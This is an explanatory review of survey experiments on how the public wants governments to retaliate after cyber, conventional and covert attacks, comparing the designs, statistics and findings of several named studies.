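# Survey experiments on public support for retaliation after cyber, conventional and covert attacks

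## The question and how survey experiments answer it

Survey experiments on retaliation measure how citizens want their government to respond when another country, or someone acting for it, attacks their own. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario, give each version to a randomly chosen group of people and compare the answers. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks, which do their damage through computer systems. The main question is whether the public wants the same response when hackers black out a city as when bombers do it for the same number of hours and at the same cost.

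If the public demands less punishment for one method of attack than for another that does the same damage, and if governments give those demands some weight, a state planning to sabotage a rival has a reason to choose that method. The target might be a power plant or, as some writers have proposed, an AI project.

Retaliation means any punitive response to an attack, from sanctions to military force. A response escalates when it crosses a threshold that the original attack did not cross, as an airstrike in answer to a hack usually does. So a government can retaliate without escalating, by imposing sanctions or hacking back. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2020), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, listed several kinds of threshold, including those that concern the weapon, such as the line between conventional and nuclear arms, and those that concern its effects, such as harm to civilians.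 People can disagree about whether a response has escalated because it may cross one kind of threshold but not another. If a hack kills two hundred people and the victim bombs an empty warehouse, the victim has crossed a line between weapons while doing far less harm. Schneider left the place of violent cyber operations on the ladder of escalation uncertain for a similar reason.

### Three rival answers

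The simplest answer is that the response to an attack depends on the damage it does. Farrell and Glaser (2017), in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*, set out this effects-based view and argued that American doctrine implicitly rested on it. In their example, an adversary causes a severe flood by attacking a dam, and it matters little to the people downstream whether the attack used software or explosives. Applied to public opinion, the view predicts that support for retaliation will rise with deaths and costs but will not change if only the weapon does.

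Farrell and Glaser thought this explanation was incomplete. They imagined a cyberattack that stops trading on the New York Stock Exchange for weeks. The United States responds by bombing the business district of the attacker's capital, destroying property worth exactly what the hack cost and hurting nobody. Judged only by their effects, the two acts are equal, but Farrell and Glaser suspected that nearly everyone would call the bombing a substantial escalation. To explain why, they borrowed from the strategist Thomas Schelling the idea of a salient line, a boundary so prominent that each side expects the other to notice it. The clearest example is the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. States treat the use of even a small nuclear weapon as different in kind, although it can do less damage than the largest conventional explosives.

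According to the means-based view, a similar line runs between cyber and conventional weapons. Scholars call such a line a firebreak, a boundary between means of attack that people are reluctant to cross even when the effects are equal. If the view is right, people will support airstrikes less after a hack than after an equally destructive bombing.

Farrell and Glaser did not draw so clean a line. They suspected that if an adversary disabled an important military system by hacking, a physical strike on a comparable military system would not look escalatory. They suggested that the line might fall elsewhere, such as between physical and purely economic damage, or between attacks that kill and attacks that do not. Those are differences in effects, so the two views are less opposed than their labels make them sound. All of this rested on intuition, and they worried that such intuitions vary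 from person to person and from state to state, which is a good reason to ask many people.

They also assumed, to keep the analysis simple, that the victim knows who attacked it. The covertness view starts from cases where it does not. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argued that support for retaliation depends most on how surely and how soon the victim identifies the attacker. If they are right, a bombing that nobody can trace for months should draw about as little support for retaliation as an equally untraceable hack, and a hack traced quickly and with certainty should draw about as much as an ordinary airstrike. One plausible reason is the fear of punishing the wrong country. Farrell and Glaser offered another reason, which is that while blame is unclear, a government can act as though it does not know the culprit and hold back without looking weak.

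In their pure forms, the views predict the following changes in support for retaliation.

| View | Hackers instead of bombers, all else equal | More deaths, all else equal | Later or less certain attribution, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects-based | No change | Rises | No change |
| Means-based | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Covertness | Little change | Little change | Falls |

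Few people would defend any row to the letter, and an experiment can find that two of these things matter at once.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertain attribution from deniability, and later sections treat the two separately. Attribution is uncertain when observers are not confident about who carried out an attack. Deniability is political, because the attacker has arranged the attack so that it can disown it, and may keep disowning it even when everyone knows the truth. In Ukraine, for example, few observers doubted where the soldiers without insignia had come from, yet Russia denied for over a year that they were its own.

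Experimenters can vary certainty about who attacked separately from whether the attacker admits it. Hedgecock and Sukin varied how confident the victim's government said it was about the attacker's identity, while the accused country stayed silent. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, showed every respondent evidence of the attacker's guilt and varied only whether the attacker admitted or denied responsibility. Outside experiments, the two are linked, since a denial can make people who distrust their own government or press doubt the attacker's guilt.

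### From a scenario to a number

Ordinary polls are bad at separating these explanations. In December 2020, news broke that Russian operatives had used software from the firm SolarWinds to break into American agencies and companies. In a poll of 2,500 Americans, described in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 per cent preferred an offensive response, whether cyber or physical. More than two thirds preferred one when asked about an imagined physical, in-person attack, sponsored by Russia, that stole large amounts of personal data. The gap looks like a firebreak, but part of it could exist because one event was real and the other invented, because the thieves took different things, or because only 48 per cent of respondents had seen much news about the hack.

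A survey experiment deals with the problem by assigning respondents at random to two or more conditions, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* defines the method. The randomisation lets researchers read differences between the groups as effects of the conditions, plus some noise.

In a hypothetical survey experiment, 1,200 adults read that a foreign country has cut off a region's electricity for four days, that repairs will cost $2 billion and that nobody has died. A randomly chosen half read that hackers broke into the software that controls the grid, while the other half read that aircraft bombed the substations. Everyone is then asked whether the government should launch airstrikes against the country responsible. This is called a vignette experiment, and the short scenario is the vignette.

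The 1,200 respondents include hawks, pacifists and people who are barely paying attention. Random assignment spreads them roughly evenly over the two groups, so the only systematic difference between the groups is the passage about hackers or aircraft. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers caused by changing that one detail. If 40 per cent of the hacking group and 52 per cent of the bombing group support airstrikes, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points (52 minus 40). In relative terms, support is 30 per cent higher in the bombing group, because 12 is 30 per cent of 40. With 600 people in each group, a standard 95 per cent margin of error is nearly six points either way, so the estimated range is roughly 6 to 18 points.

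The effect is also separate from the level of support. The same 12 points could be the difference between 10 and 22 per cent support or between 70 and 82, and a government would interpret those two results very differently.

A factorial design varies two or more details and includes every combination. If the grid story also varies the number of deaths, either none or 200, there are four versions with 300 readers each. The researcher can then compare the effect of the weapon with the effect of the deaths. The design also reveals interactions. For example, 200 deaths might add 20 points of support after a bombing but only 8 after a hack. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) presented a design of this type to find out whether the instrument or the effect of an attack matters more for retaliation. Its nine scenarios described a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American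 power plant that caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

Each added detail multiplies the number of versions. Seven details with three settings each make 2,187 versions, far too many to give each its own group. A conjoint experiment instead sets every detail at random for each scenario, and often has each person judge several scenarios. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto 2014) showed how to estimate the effect of each detail separately from such data. In the power grid example, the researcher subtracts average support across all the scenarios with bombers from average support across all those with hackers. The deaths, the cost and the identity of the attacker balance out because they were also set at random. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave 2023) used a conjoint experiment to study how Americans respond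 to cyberattacks. Each effect is an average over the mix of scenarios the researcher built, so if the weapon matters only when people die, a design made up mostly of attacks without deaths will make the weapon look unimportant.

### What readers infer from the word "cyberattack"

Random assignment ensures that similar groups read different words, but the situations they then picture may differ in more than one respect. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, named and formalized the condition needed to rule this out. Let Z be the wording, 1 for the hackers and 0 for the bombers, and let B<sub>i</sub>(Z) be what respondent i believes about the background of the story after reading that wording. Information equivalence requires that B<sub>i</sub>(1) = B<sub>i</sub>(0) for every respondent. When the condition fails, the difference between the groups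 is still an effect of the wording, but it may not be the effect of what the wording was supposed to vary.

Their main demonstration used a different label. In July 2015 they gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country building nuclear weapons, described as either a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked about background facts that the label should not have affected, such as the country's religion and its trade with the United States ten years earlier. In the basic version, the two groups' beliefs differed on every one of these questions. Respondents who read "democracy" thought the country was richer, more Christian and more likely to be an American ally. They were sensibly filling in missing details with what usually goes together in the real world.

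How much this matters varies by case. Better designs did not change the democracy study's conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy, but a new design did change a finding about drones. Earlier work had found that the public supports military action more readily when drones replace soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may choose drones where ground troops would face unusual danger, so respondents could infer something about the conflict from the weapon used. When they revised the design of Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, support no longer differed between drone strikes and ground troops.

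The word "cyberattack" can also lead respondents to assume details that the story leaves out. Sarah Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks than after physical attacks with the same consequences. Writing in Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, they guessed that this may be because a hacker is harder to identify than the owner of a missile, because deaths from a failed grid or water supply come days later, or because hacking is less frightening than bombing. If respondents assume that the attacker is harder to identify, an apparent effect of the means of attack is partly an effect of covertness, and a study that doesn't specify attribution cannot separate the two.

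Researchers have some ways to limit what respondents assume about details a vignette leaves out. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but with little else. This supports stating in the vignette how certain the government is and how long the investigation took, as Hedgecock and Sukin did. But a vignette that specifies too much stops being believable. Schneider's nine scenarios include a nuclear attack with economic effects, and respondents who find that implausible may assume there were casualties anyway.

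Dafoe and colleagues had the most success when they wrote an accident into the story, so that respondents had no reason to read anything into the detail that varied. In the grid case, a backup line could hold or fail by chance, which would change the damage without changing what readers think the attacker intended. It is much harder to invent an accident that determines whether the attacker uses hackers or bombers.

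Respondents' extra assumptions spoil a result if the aim is to choose among the three theories. They may help predict the reaction to a real cyberattack, since attribution is often slow and doubtful in real cases too, but only if they fit the case. If the victim knows within a day who did it, an experiment whose respondents pictured months of doubt will understate public support for retaliation.

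## Attacks with equal damage carried out by different means

In two survey experiments, people who read about a cyberattack were less supportive of retaliation than people who read about a conventional attack that did the same harm, which suggests that the public responds to more than damage. The findings differ for attacks that kill. Kreps and Schneider found a wide gap between cyber and conventional attacks that had left thousands dead. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the gap closes once a cyberattack causes deaths.

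### Thousands dead, by three kinds of weapon

Rumours circulated in Washington in early 2018 that a forthcoming review of nuclear policy would threaten a nuclear response to a major cyberattack on American infrastructure. Kreps and Schneider argued in Good Authority that adversaries would believe such a threat only if Americans widely supported it. To find out what Americans would support, they recruited almost 1,100 US citizens on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay.

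Kreps and Schneider studied what kind of retaliation people would support after an attack on critical American infrastructure, and whether the weapon still mattered when the casualties or financial losses were the same. Each respondent read about an attack carried out with computers, airstrikes or nuclear weapons. The serious versions involved heavy financial losses, many casualties, or radiation and fallout, and some respondents read milder versions.

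Among respondents given a scenario in which an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. At the same death toll, support was therefore 13 points, or about a quarter, lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack. Still, about two in five respondents were willing to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes, so their reluctance was far from an absolute prohibition.

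How far to trust the 13 points depends on how many people were in each group. For two groups of n people, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / n + 0.55 × 0.45 / n).

The 42 and 55 per cent come only from people whose scenario killed thousands, so the groups were smaller than the 360 or so people per weapon in the full sample. Schneider laid out nine scenarios, and an even split of 1,100 people gives about 120 per scenario. At that size the margin on the 13-point gap is a little over 12 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 point to about 25. With 360 people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points and the gap would be safely above zero. If the milder versions came on top of the nine, the groups were smaller than 120 and the range is wider. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, which is more than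 the gap.

The evidence for the broader finding is stronger. Kreps and Schneider reported a statistically significant overall gap between cyberattacks and physical attacks with the same kind of consequences. Schneider described the same gap in October 2019, in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option*. A comparison across all the kinds of harm can draw on the whole sample, about 360 people per weapon. The 13-point figure was an example chosen for general readers, and because writers tend to choose vivid examples, it may well be larger than the typical gap.

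The 20-point difference between cyber and nuclear attacks is well outside a 12-point margin, but the 7-point difference between conventional and nuclear attacks is well inside it and may be due to chance. This is a slight problem for the means-based view, because Farrell and Glaser took the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as their clearest example. But airstrikes may be the wrong response to ask about here. Of the people who read that a nuclear attack had killed thousands of Americans, 38 per cent were not willing to launch airstrikes. That figure presumably includes some people who were afraid of fighting a nuclear power, and it may also include others who wanted something much harsher than airstrikes.

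### What the gap could mean

The gap between 42 and 55 per cent has more than one possible explanation. An airstrike is a response in kind to a bombing, but after a hack it means moving from one kind of weapon to another. Respondents might have thought the two attacks equally bad and still hesitated to make that move, as the idea of a firebreak predicts. Or they might have thought the hack less serious and wanted less retaliation of every sort.

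If the firebreak between cyber and conventional weapons explains the gap, support for hacking back should hold up after a cyberattack, because hacking back doesn't cross it. Support apparently did not hold up very well. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, covered the journal article that Kreps and Schneider drew from their survey and reported that, in many cases, respondents were unwilling to endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an airstrike. This is a journalist's paraphrase without percentages, so it is only weak evidence that reluctance to change weapons doesn't explain the whole gap.

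According to Marks, one reason for this reluctance was that many respondents feared the United States would suffer more than its adversaries in a long cyber conflict, because it depends more on the internet. Because of that fear, someone could prefer not to retaliate for a hack even if they thought it was as bad as a bombing and attached no importance to the difference in means.

Kreps and Schneider also guessed that respondents might have been unable to imagine how they would feel if a cyberattack killed thousands, an explanation they put first in Good Authority. Cyberattacks had so far disrupted payments, interfered with elections and taken down websites, but they had not directly killed anyone. If this guess is right, the 42 per cent reflects the public's lack of experience with deadly cyberattacks, and the gap could shrink quickly after the first one.

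### Attacks on a railway, shown as television news

Shandler and colleagues tried to make the attack easier to imagine. In October 2018 they ran their main experiment with 1,848 adults: 607 in the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and 597 in Britain and 644 in Israel, recruited on two other survey platforms. Most respondents watched a breaking-news report of a terrorist attack on a railway. The professionally produced clips all used the same presenter, carried the branding of NBC News, Sky News or Israel's Channel 2, and featured local cities and rail companies. The researchers presented the report as authentic and explained only at the end that they had scripted it.

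Four groups each watched a different clip. In the two lethal clips, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten more. In the two non-lethal clips, an attack on the railway's headquarters led to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. One clip in each pair attributed the event to a cyberattack and the other to conventional terrorism. A fifth, control group watched no clip.

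All participants then rated several kinds of retaliation from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). The researchers excluded two items on sanctions and diplomacy, because answers to them did not correlate with the rest, and averaged the remaining four, which asked about cyber strikes and missile strikes against military and civilian targets. The average scores were as follows.

| What respondents watched | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | All three |
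|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, seven dead | 3.24 | 2.55 | 3.98 | 3.26 |
| Conventional attack, seven dead | 3.21 | 2.80 | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Cyberattack, money stolen | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.64 | 3.02 |
| Conventional attack, money stolen | 3.07 | 2.53 | 4.07 | 3.23 |
| No video | 3.45 | 2.61 | 4.23 | 3.33 |

The weapon and the harm both affected support for retaliation, by similar amounts. After adjusting for country, politics, age, gender and a few other traits, Shandler and colleagues found that support was 0.19 points lower after the cyberattacks than after the conventional ones, and 0.21 points lower after the thefts than after the derailments. Differences of that size would very rarely arise by chance in a sample this large. Neither difference is big. Respondents one step further to the right on a seven-point political scale were 0.25 points more supportive, so a respondent's politics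 could easily outweigh the effect of the weapon.

Support for retaliation differed more between countries than between cyber and conventional attacks or between lethal and nonlethal ones. Israelis who watched a cyberattack that only stole money supported retaliation more (3.64) than Americans who watched a conventional attack that killed seven people (3.21). All the American and British averages were below 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, so the "strong support for retaliation" that the article's abstract reports after lethal cyber terrorism must be strong only relative to the other groups.

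In the non-lethal clips, the attackers stole money from credit cards, which is natural for hackers but strange for conventional terrorists. Respondents who watched the conventional version may have imagined a break-in, hostages or explosives to make sense of the story. If so, they were responding to a more violent event than those who watched the hacking version, and the difference between the two groups overstates the effect of the weapon. Shandler and colleagues suggested that a cyberattack without deaths may look more like crime than terrorism. Viewers could reasonably see credit card theft that way, so a blackout would have been a fairer test.

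### Whether deaths close the gap

Shandler and colleagues concluded that cyberattacks, unlike conventional attacks, have a lethality threshold, meaning that a cyberattack has to kill someone before the public demands retaliation as strongly as it would after a conventional attack. This fits an earlier finding by Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, that casualties matter a great deal to support for airstrikes after a cyberattack.

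The case for a threshold rests on two comparisons. After the thefts, adjusted support was about 0.22 points lower if the attackers had used hacking, a statistically significant gap. After the lethal derailments, it was 0.15 points lower, with a p-value of 0.079. If the weapon made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. By convention, researchers call a gap significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent, so Shandler and colleagues treated the two kinds of lethal attack as equal.

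The 0.15-point gap for lethal attacks narrowly misses significance, which is poor evidence that there is no gap. Its confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly zero to 0.32 points. To show that deaths close the gap, the gap must be shown to be smaller for lethal attacks than for non-lethal ones. The difference between the two gaps is only 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, so the gap could have shrunk a lot when people died, stayed the same, or grown.

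The pattern also varied by country. If there is a threshold, a gap should appear after the thefts but not after the derailments. In Britain, the unadjusted gap was wider after the derailments (0.25 points) than after the thefts (0.13). Israel had a gap after both, 0.25 after the derailments and 0.43 after the thefts. Americans showed the predicted pattern, with a small gap after the thefts and essentially none after the derailments, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. With about 120 people per group in each country, none of these national patterns is very reliable on its own.

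The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, in which the harm and the weapon each have a modest, separate effect and the first death has no special effect. Seven deaths, compared with a theft, raised average support for retaliation by similar amounts whether the attack was a hack (0.24 points) or conventional (0.19 points). Using hackers also lowered support by similar amounts, before adjustment, whether the attack was lethal (0.16 points) or a theft (0.21 points). If so, a state that sabotaged a railway by hacking would face somewhat less public demand for retaliation than if it used conventional means, and it would keep most of that advantage even if the sabotage killed people.

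People in the control group, who watched no video, supported retaliation about as strongly (3.33) as people who watched a conventional attack kill seven passengers (3.42). Shandler and colleagues had not expected this. They suspected that respondents imagined the worst when the attack was unspecified, and a follow-up experiment with 737 people in the same three countries confirmed that they pictured an attack with many casualties. This is an extreme form of the problem of information equivalence, because respondents assumed severe damage when the researchers left it unspecified.

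### Anger and fear

Shandler and colleagues also asked why watching an attack might make people want retaliation. They expected the reason to be anger, because angry people want to correct an injustice, whereas frightened people tend to want protection. Earlier research on conventional terrorism had linked fear to support for precautions such as surveillance and to weaker support for military action. The clips produced both emotions. On six-point scales, average anxiety was 2.35 in the control group and about 3 or higher after every clip. Average anger was 1.36 in the control group and reached 2.38 after the lethal conventional attack.

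Shandler and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the clips' effect on support for retaliation passed through anger. This involves multiplying two estimates. The first is how much the clips changed anger. Compared with watching nothing, watching a cyberattack raised anger by 0.66 points. The second is how much support for retaliation rises with anger among people who watched the same thing and have similar politics, age, gender and nationality. In the cyber analysis, that was 0.15 points of support for each point of anger. The product, 0.10, is the estimated effect of the cyberattack clip on support by way of anger. For conventional attacks, the product was 0.91 × 0.12, or about 0.11. Both results were clearly above zero. Shandler and colleagues did not find the same pathway when they replaced anger with anxiety or perceived threat.

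The researchers randomly assigned the clips, so they can conclude that the clips caused the anger, but they did not randomly assign the anger itself. People with a vengeful temperament may both anger easily and favour missile strikes. In that case, the two would be correlated even if anger at the time had no effect on opinion. Treating the second estimate, which links anger to support for retaliation, as causal requires assuming that no such trait remains after the adjustments. Statisticians call this assumption sequential ignorability. Shandler and colleagues calculated that a hidden trait would need an implausibly large influence to eliminate the result. That is reassuring, but an experiment that directly raised or calmed people's anger would be far better evidence.

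The choice of baseline causes a further difficulty. Both analyses compared viewers with a control group whose members watched no clip and had imagined a massacre. Overall, people who watched a cyberattack supported retaliation less than the control group did, by 0.31 points. Shandler and colleagues wrote that anger accounts for a substantial part of the increased support after an attack, but support did not increase relative to this baseline. The estimates imply only that support would have been about 0.10 points lower still if the clip had not made people angry, which may be true but is a much smaller claim.

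The analysis also doesn't explain why hacking drew less support for retaliation than conventional terrorism, since it never compared the two directly. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. Conventional attacks raised anger by about 0.25 points more than cyberattacks did, and each point of anger was associated with 0.12 to 0.15 points more support. Anger would therefore account for 0.03 or 0.04 points of the 0.19-point gap in support, or about a fifth, even if its association with support is wholly causal. Anger explains the differences between countries no better. After the lethal cyberattack, Americans reported much more anger than Israelis (2.71 against 1.93) but wanted considerably less retaliation.

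Shandler and colleagues concluded that governments seeking restraint should try to calm public anger and speak to people's fears, while governments that want to strike should stir up anger. The estimates suggest that either approach would have little effect. Reducing anger by one point on the six-point scale, about as much as the lethal conventional attack had raised it, would lower support by 0.15 points at most.

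### Why the two experiments differ

If there is no good evidence that deaths close the gap, the two experiments conflict much less than their conclusions do. Their estimates still differ in size, but they are easier to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. Kreps and Schneider's gap of 13 percentage points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 0.15-point gap between lethal hacking and lethal conventional terrorism is about an eighth, or roughly 6 percentage points on a question like Kreps and Schneider's. The margins of error are about 12 points on one estimate and 7 on the other, so chance could easily produce that difference.

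The results for Americans are harder to explain. Kreps and Schneider found a gap among them after deadly attacks, while Shandler and colleagues found none. Both teams recruited their Americans on Mechanical Turk, so the type of sample can't explain the difference. But each comparison had only about 120 people per group, and a true gap of around 5 points would be consistent with both results, given their margins of error. Neither experiment was large enough to measure a gap that small.

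Apart from chance, several differences in design could explain the disagreement, but no one has varied them one at a time. One is the death toll, which was thousands in one case and seven in the other. Respondents may have found a hack that kills thousands hard to imagine. A bombing on that scale has a precedent in the attacks of September 11 and a hack has none, so the two scenarios may have felt unequal even though the number of deaths was the same. A hacked train that derails and kills seven people is easy to picture. Without this difference in how easily people can imagine the attacks, the death tolls would make the disagreement harder to explain, because thousands of deaths should meet any threshold that seven deaths can meet.

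The video format may also have narrowed the gap. A news report of a derailment shows what readers of a written scenario have to imagine, and the deaths happen at once. Two of the reasons Kreps and Schneider suggested for their gap, delayed deaths and the lack of visible violence, therefore do not apply to a train crash on television. If those reasons produced part of the gap, video of a sudden disaster should shrink it. Shandler and colleagues argued that professional news clips are more realistic than written vignettes, but they did not give some respondents the same attack in writing, so the effect of the format is still a guess.

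The attackers also differed. Shandler and colleagues described terrorism in every clip, while Kreps and Schneider were concerned with threats that one country makes to deter another. Respondents would assume that a bombing was meant as political violence, but they might doubt this of a hack unless it was called terrorism. The label could therefore narrow the gap between responses to hacking and bombing. There is also less reason to fear a war with a terrorist group than with a nuclear-armed state. Leal and Musgrave found that Americans favour harsher retaliation when either a terrorist group or a state agency is behind a cyberattack, which suggests that respondents take both seriously. But they tested only cyberattacks, so their results cannot show whether the kind of attacker changes the gap.

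The perpetrator of the railway hacks was also still unidentified. Doubt about who was responsible could lower support for retaliation after a hack in either experiment, and Hedgecock and Sukin set out to test this explanation. It makes the results from Israel slightly puzzling. Shandler and colleagues suggested that Israelis could more easily picture a likely attacker because of the country's ongoing conflicts. If so, doubt should have mattered least in Israel, but the overall gap between cyber and conventional attacks was widest there.

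The most important difference may be in what the two teams measured. Kreps and Schneider's 42 and 55 per cent refer to airstrikes alone, whereas Shandler and colleagues averaged support for missile strikes with support for cyber strikes. If support for missile strikes were 0.5 points lower after a deadly hack than after a deadly bombing, but support for cyber strikes were 0.2 points higher because people prefer to respond in kind, the average would be only 0.15 points lower. That is the gap the railway experiment found, and it would hide a substantial reluctance to respond to a cyberattack with missiles. Shandler and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could check this by analysing the missile and cyber items separately.

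## How deaths, costs, targets and attackers change responses to cyberattacks

Experiments in which every attack is a hack can show how much the damage and the attacker's identity matter, because the means of attack doesn't vary. Deaths seem to increase support mainly for airstrikes. Americans are much more willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that kills people than after one that steals money, but their support for sanctions or hacking back hardly changes. Very large economic losses can also increase support for harsher retaliation, even when nobody dies.

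### Meltdowns and bank thefts

Kreps and Das recruited 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk for what they called the first known study of public attitudes to cyber security. They published it in 2017, soon after the accusations of Russian hacking in the 2016 presidential election, and named Russia as the likely culprit in every scenario. The scenarios differed in four details, two of which concerned the damage. Each detail had two settings, making sixteen versions.

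| What the hackers did | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Caused uncontrolled transfers of money out of several banks | Hundreds of Americans lost $3 billion in savings | Thousands lost $30 billion |
| Caused core meltdowns at several nuclear power plants | Hundreds died and hundreds more had radiation sickness | Thousands died or fell ill |

The other two details concerned blame. Intelligence officials said Russia was either "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and their assessment either had bipartisan support or did not. Kreps and Das call the fatal attacks "kinetic" because of their physical consequences. The word usually refers to attacks with bombs or missiles, but all the attacks in this experiment were hacks.

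Kreps and Das then asked about four responses: gathering more information first, economic sanctions, a similar cyberattack on Russia, and airstrikes. Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher after the meltdowns than after the bank thefts. Since roughly a third of all respondents supported airstrikes, this implies that about 17 per cent supported them after the thefts and 49 per cent after the meltdowns. The 49 per cent is not far from the 42 per cent that Kreps and Schneider later found for a cyberattack that killed thousands.

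Support for sanctions and for hacking back did not change when people died. Support for sanctions had limited room to rise because it was already between 76 and 90 per cent, depending on the respondent's party. But if deaths made people want more punishment of every kind, support for hacking back should probably have risen too. Respondents seem to have thought sanctions and hacking back were suitable after either attack, while many thought airstrikes were suitable only after the deadly one. On these results, an attacker who avoided killing anyone would face much less public support for airstrikes but about as much for the other responses.

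This may also help explain why deaths mattered less in the railway experiment described earlier, where Shandler and colleagues compared a deadly derailment with a theft. In standard deviations, the effect of deaths was roughly three times as large in Kreps and Das's experiment. The derailment killed far fewer people (seven) than the attacks in Kreps and Das's experiment (hundreds or thousands), which may explain some of the difference. But the railway experiment also averaged support for missile strikes with support for cyber strikes. If deaths affect only support for missile strikes, averaging the two would cut the measured effect by about half.

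#### Did the number of deaths matter?

Making the attack about ten times larger raised support for airstrikes by almost 4 points, which just missed statistical significance. Kreps and Das concluded that people seemed unable to distinguish between attacks that differed only by orders of magnitude. That conclusion is too strong. Since the estimate just missed significance, its margin of error is about 4 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 8 points. The estimate also pools the thefts with the meltdowns, so a larger death toll may have increased support while a larger theft did not, or the reverse.

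Respondents who read about hundreds of deaths did not see the version with thousands, so they could not compare the two. A nuclear meltdown that kills hundreds of people is already a national catastrophe, and it isn't obvious how much more willing to retaliate someone should be if it kills thousands. Hedgecock and Sukin likewise found that scale made little difference, in an experiment designed mainly to study attribution. Neither result implies that people would react the same way to one death as to a thousand.

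#### Radiation as well as deaths

The 32-point difference may not be due to deaths alone, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. One hit nuclear plants, spread radioactive contamination over a wide area and made people ill, while the other hit banks. Some respondents may have wanted airstrikes because of the radiation, or because an attack on a nuclear plant seemed like an act of war whether or not anyone died. Another difference is that a bank or a government can, at least in principle, return stolen money.

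The bank scenario also concentrates the loss on oddly few people. If "hundreds" of Americans means about 500, a loss of $3 billion comes to $6 million each. Respondents who worked this out would have pictured very rich victims, and the public may react more strongly to other kinds of economic attack. A smaller loss for each of several million households would have been a fairer comparison with the meltdowns.

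Kreps and Das acknowledged that the scenarios differed in kind but thought this "nearly inevitable" because they wanted to test the effect of deaths. They could have avoided it by having hackers attack the same nuclear plants in both versions, with the containment buildings holding in one and failing in the other. Dafoe and colleagues recommended writing this kind of accident into scenarios. The 32-point effect is that of a deadly nuclear disaster compared with a bank robbery, and the effect of deaths alone is probably smaller.

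#### Agreement between the parties

Support for sanctions, a similar cyberattack and airstrikes was about 6 points higher when respondents read that the intelligence assessment had bipartisan backing than when they read that it did not. This difference was much smaller than the effect of the meltdowns on support for airstrikes, but it applied to all three punishments. Kreps and Das suggested that in a polarised country, people may treat agreement between the parties as a sign that the evidence is good. If so, the effect has as much to do with attribution as with partisanship. Because every respondent read one version or the other, the difference could also come from open disagreement lowering support rather than agreement raising it.

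Using "almost certainly" instead of "probably" had no appreciable effect, although American intelligence agencies use "probably" for a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certainly" for 95 to 99 per cent. Kreps and Das thought that respondents might not have distinguished between the two phrases, or that the information about the parties might have masked their effect.

Respondents' feelings about Russia had little to do with their willingness to bomb it. Democrats were more hostile to Russia than Republicans were, yet 33 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans supported airstrikes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, respondents worried about escalation with a nuclear-armed country. Kreps and Das therefore suspected that fear of a nuclear power had reduced support for airstrikes in both parties. Support for bombing a weaker country after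 the same attack might well be higher.

### Weighing deaths against dollars

Leal and Musgrave avoided the problem with the banks and the nuclear plants by using a conjoint design, which can pair any death toll with any target. They found that deaths and economic damage both increased support for harsher retaliation. Attacks that killed many people drew the most drastic responses, according to a summary of the article in Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*. Attacks that caused billions of dollars in economic damage drew about the same retaliation as attacks that killed several people.

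If "several" means five deaths and "billions" means $2 billion, respondents treated one death like a loss of about $400 million. That ratio may not hold for larger or smaller attacks. Leal and Musgrave found a nonlinear relationship between an attack's effects and people's reactions, so ten times the damage need not produce ten times the demand for punishment. The rough equivalence still suggests that people weigh deaths very heavily but also consider financial losses.

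The equivalence also fits the other experiments. In the railway experiment, people wanted somewhat more retaliation after seven deaths than after a theft of tens of millions of dollars, a sum far below the billions that Leal and Musgrave's respondents treated like several deaths. In Kreps and Das's experiment, hundreds or thousands of deaths outweighed thefts of $3 billion and $30 billion by a wide margin, which is consistent with a few billion dollars being worth only several lives. The three experiments used different questions and scenarios, so they cannot establish an exact ranking, but their results fit a rough order, with tens of millions of dollars at the bottom, several deaths and billions of dollars in the middle, and mass deaths at the top.

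That order fits poorly with the lethality threshold that Shandler and colleagues proposed. Leal and Musgrave saw no "bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. They described both judgements of severity and preferences about retaliation as lying on a continuum. There could still be a small jump at the first death within a pattern that looks smooth overall. But if a purely economic attack can draw the same response as a deadly one, deaths are not necessary for the public to support harsh retaliation.

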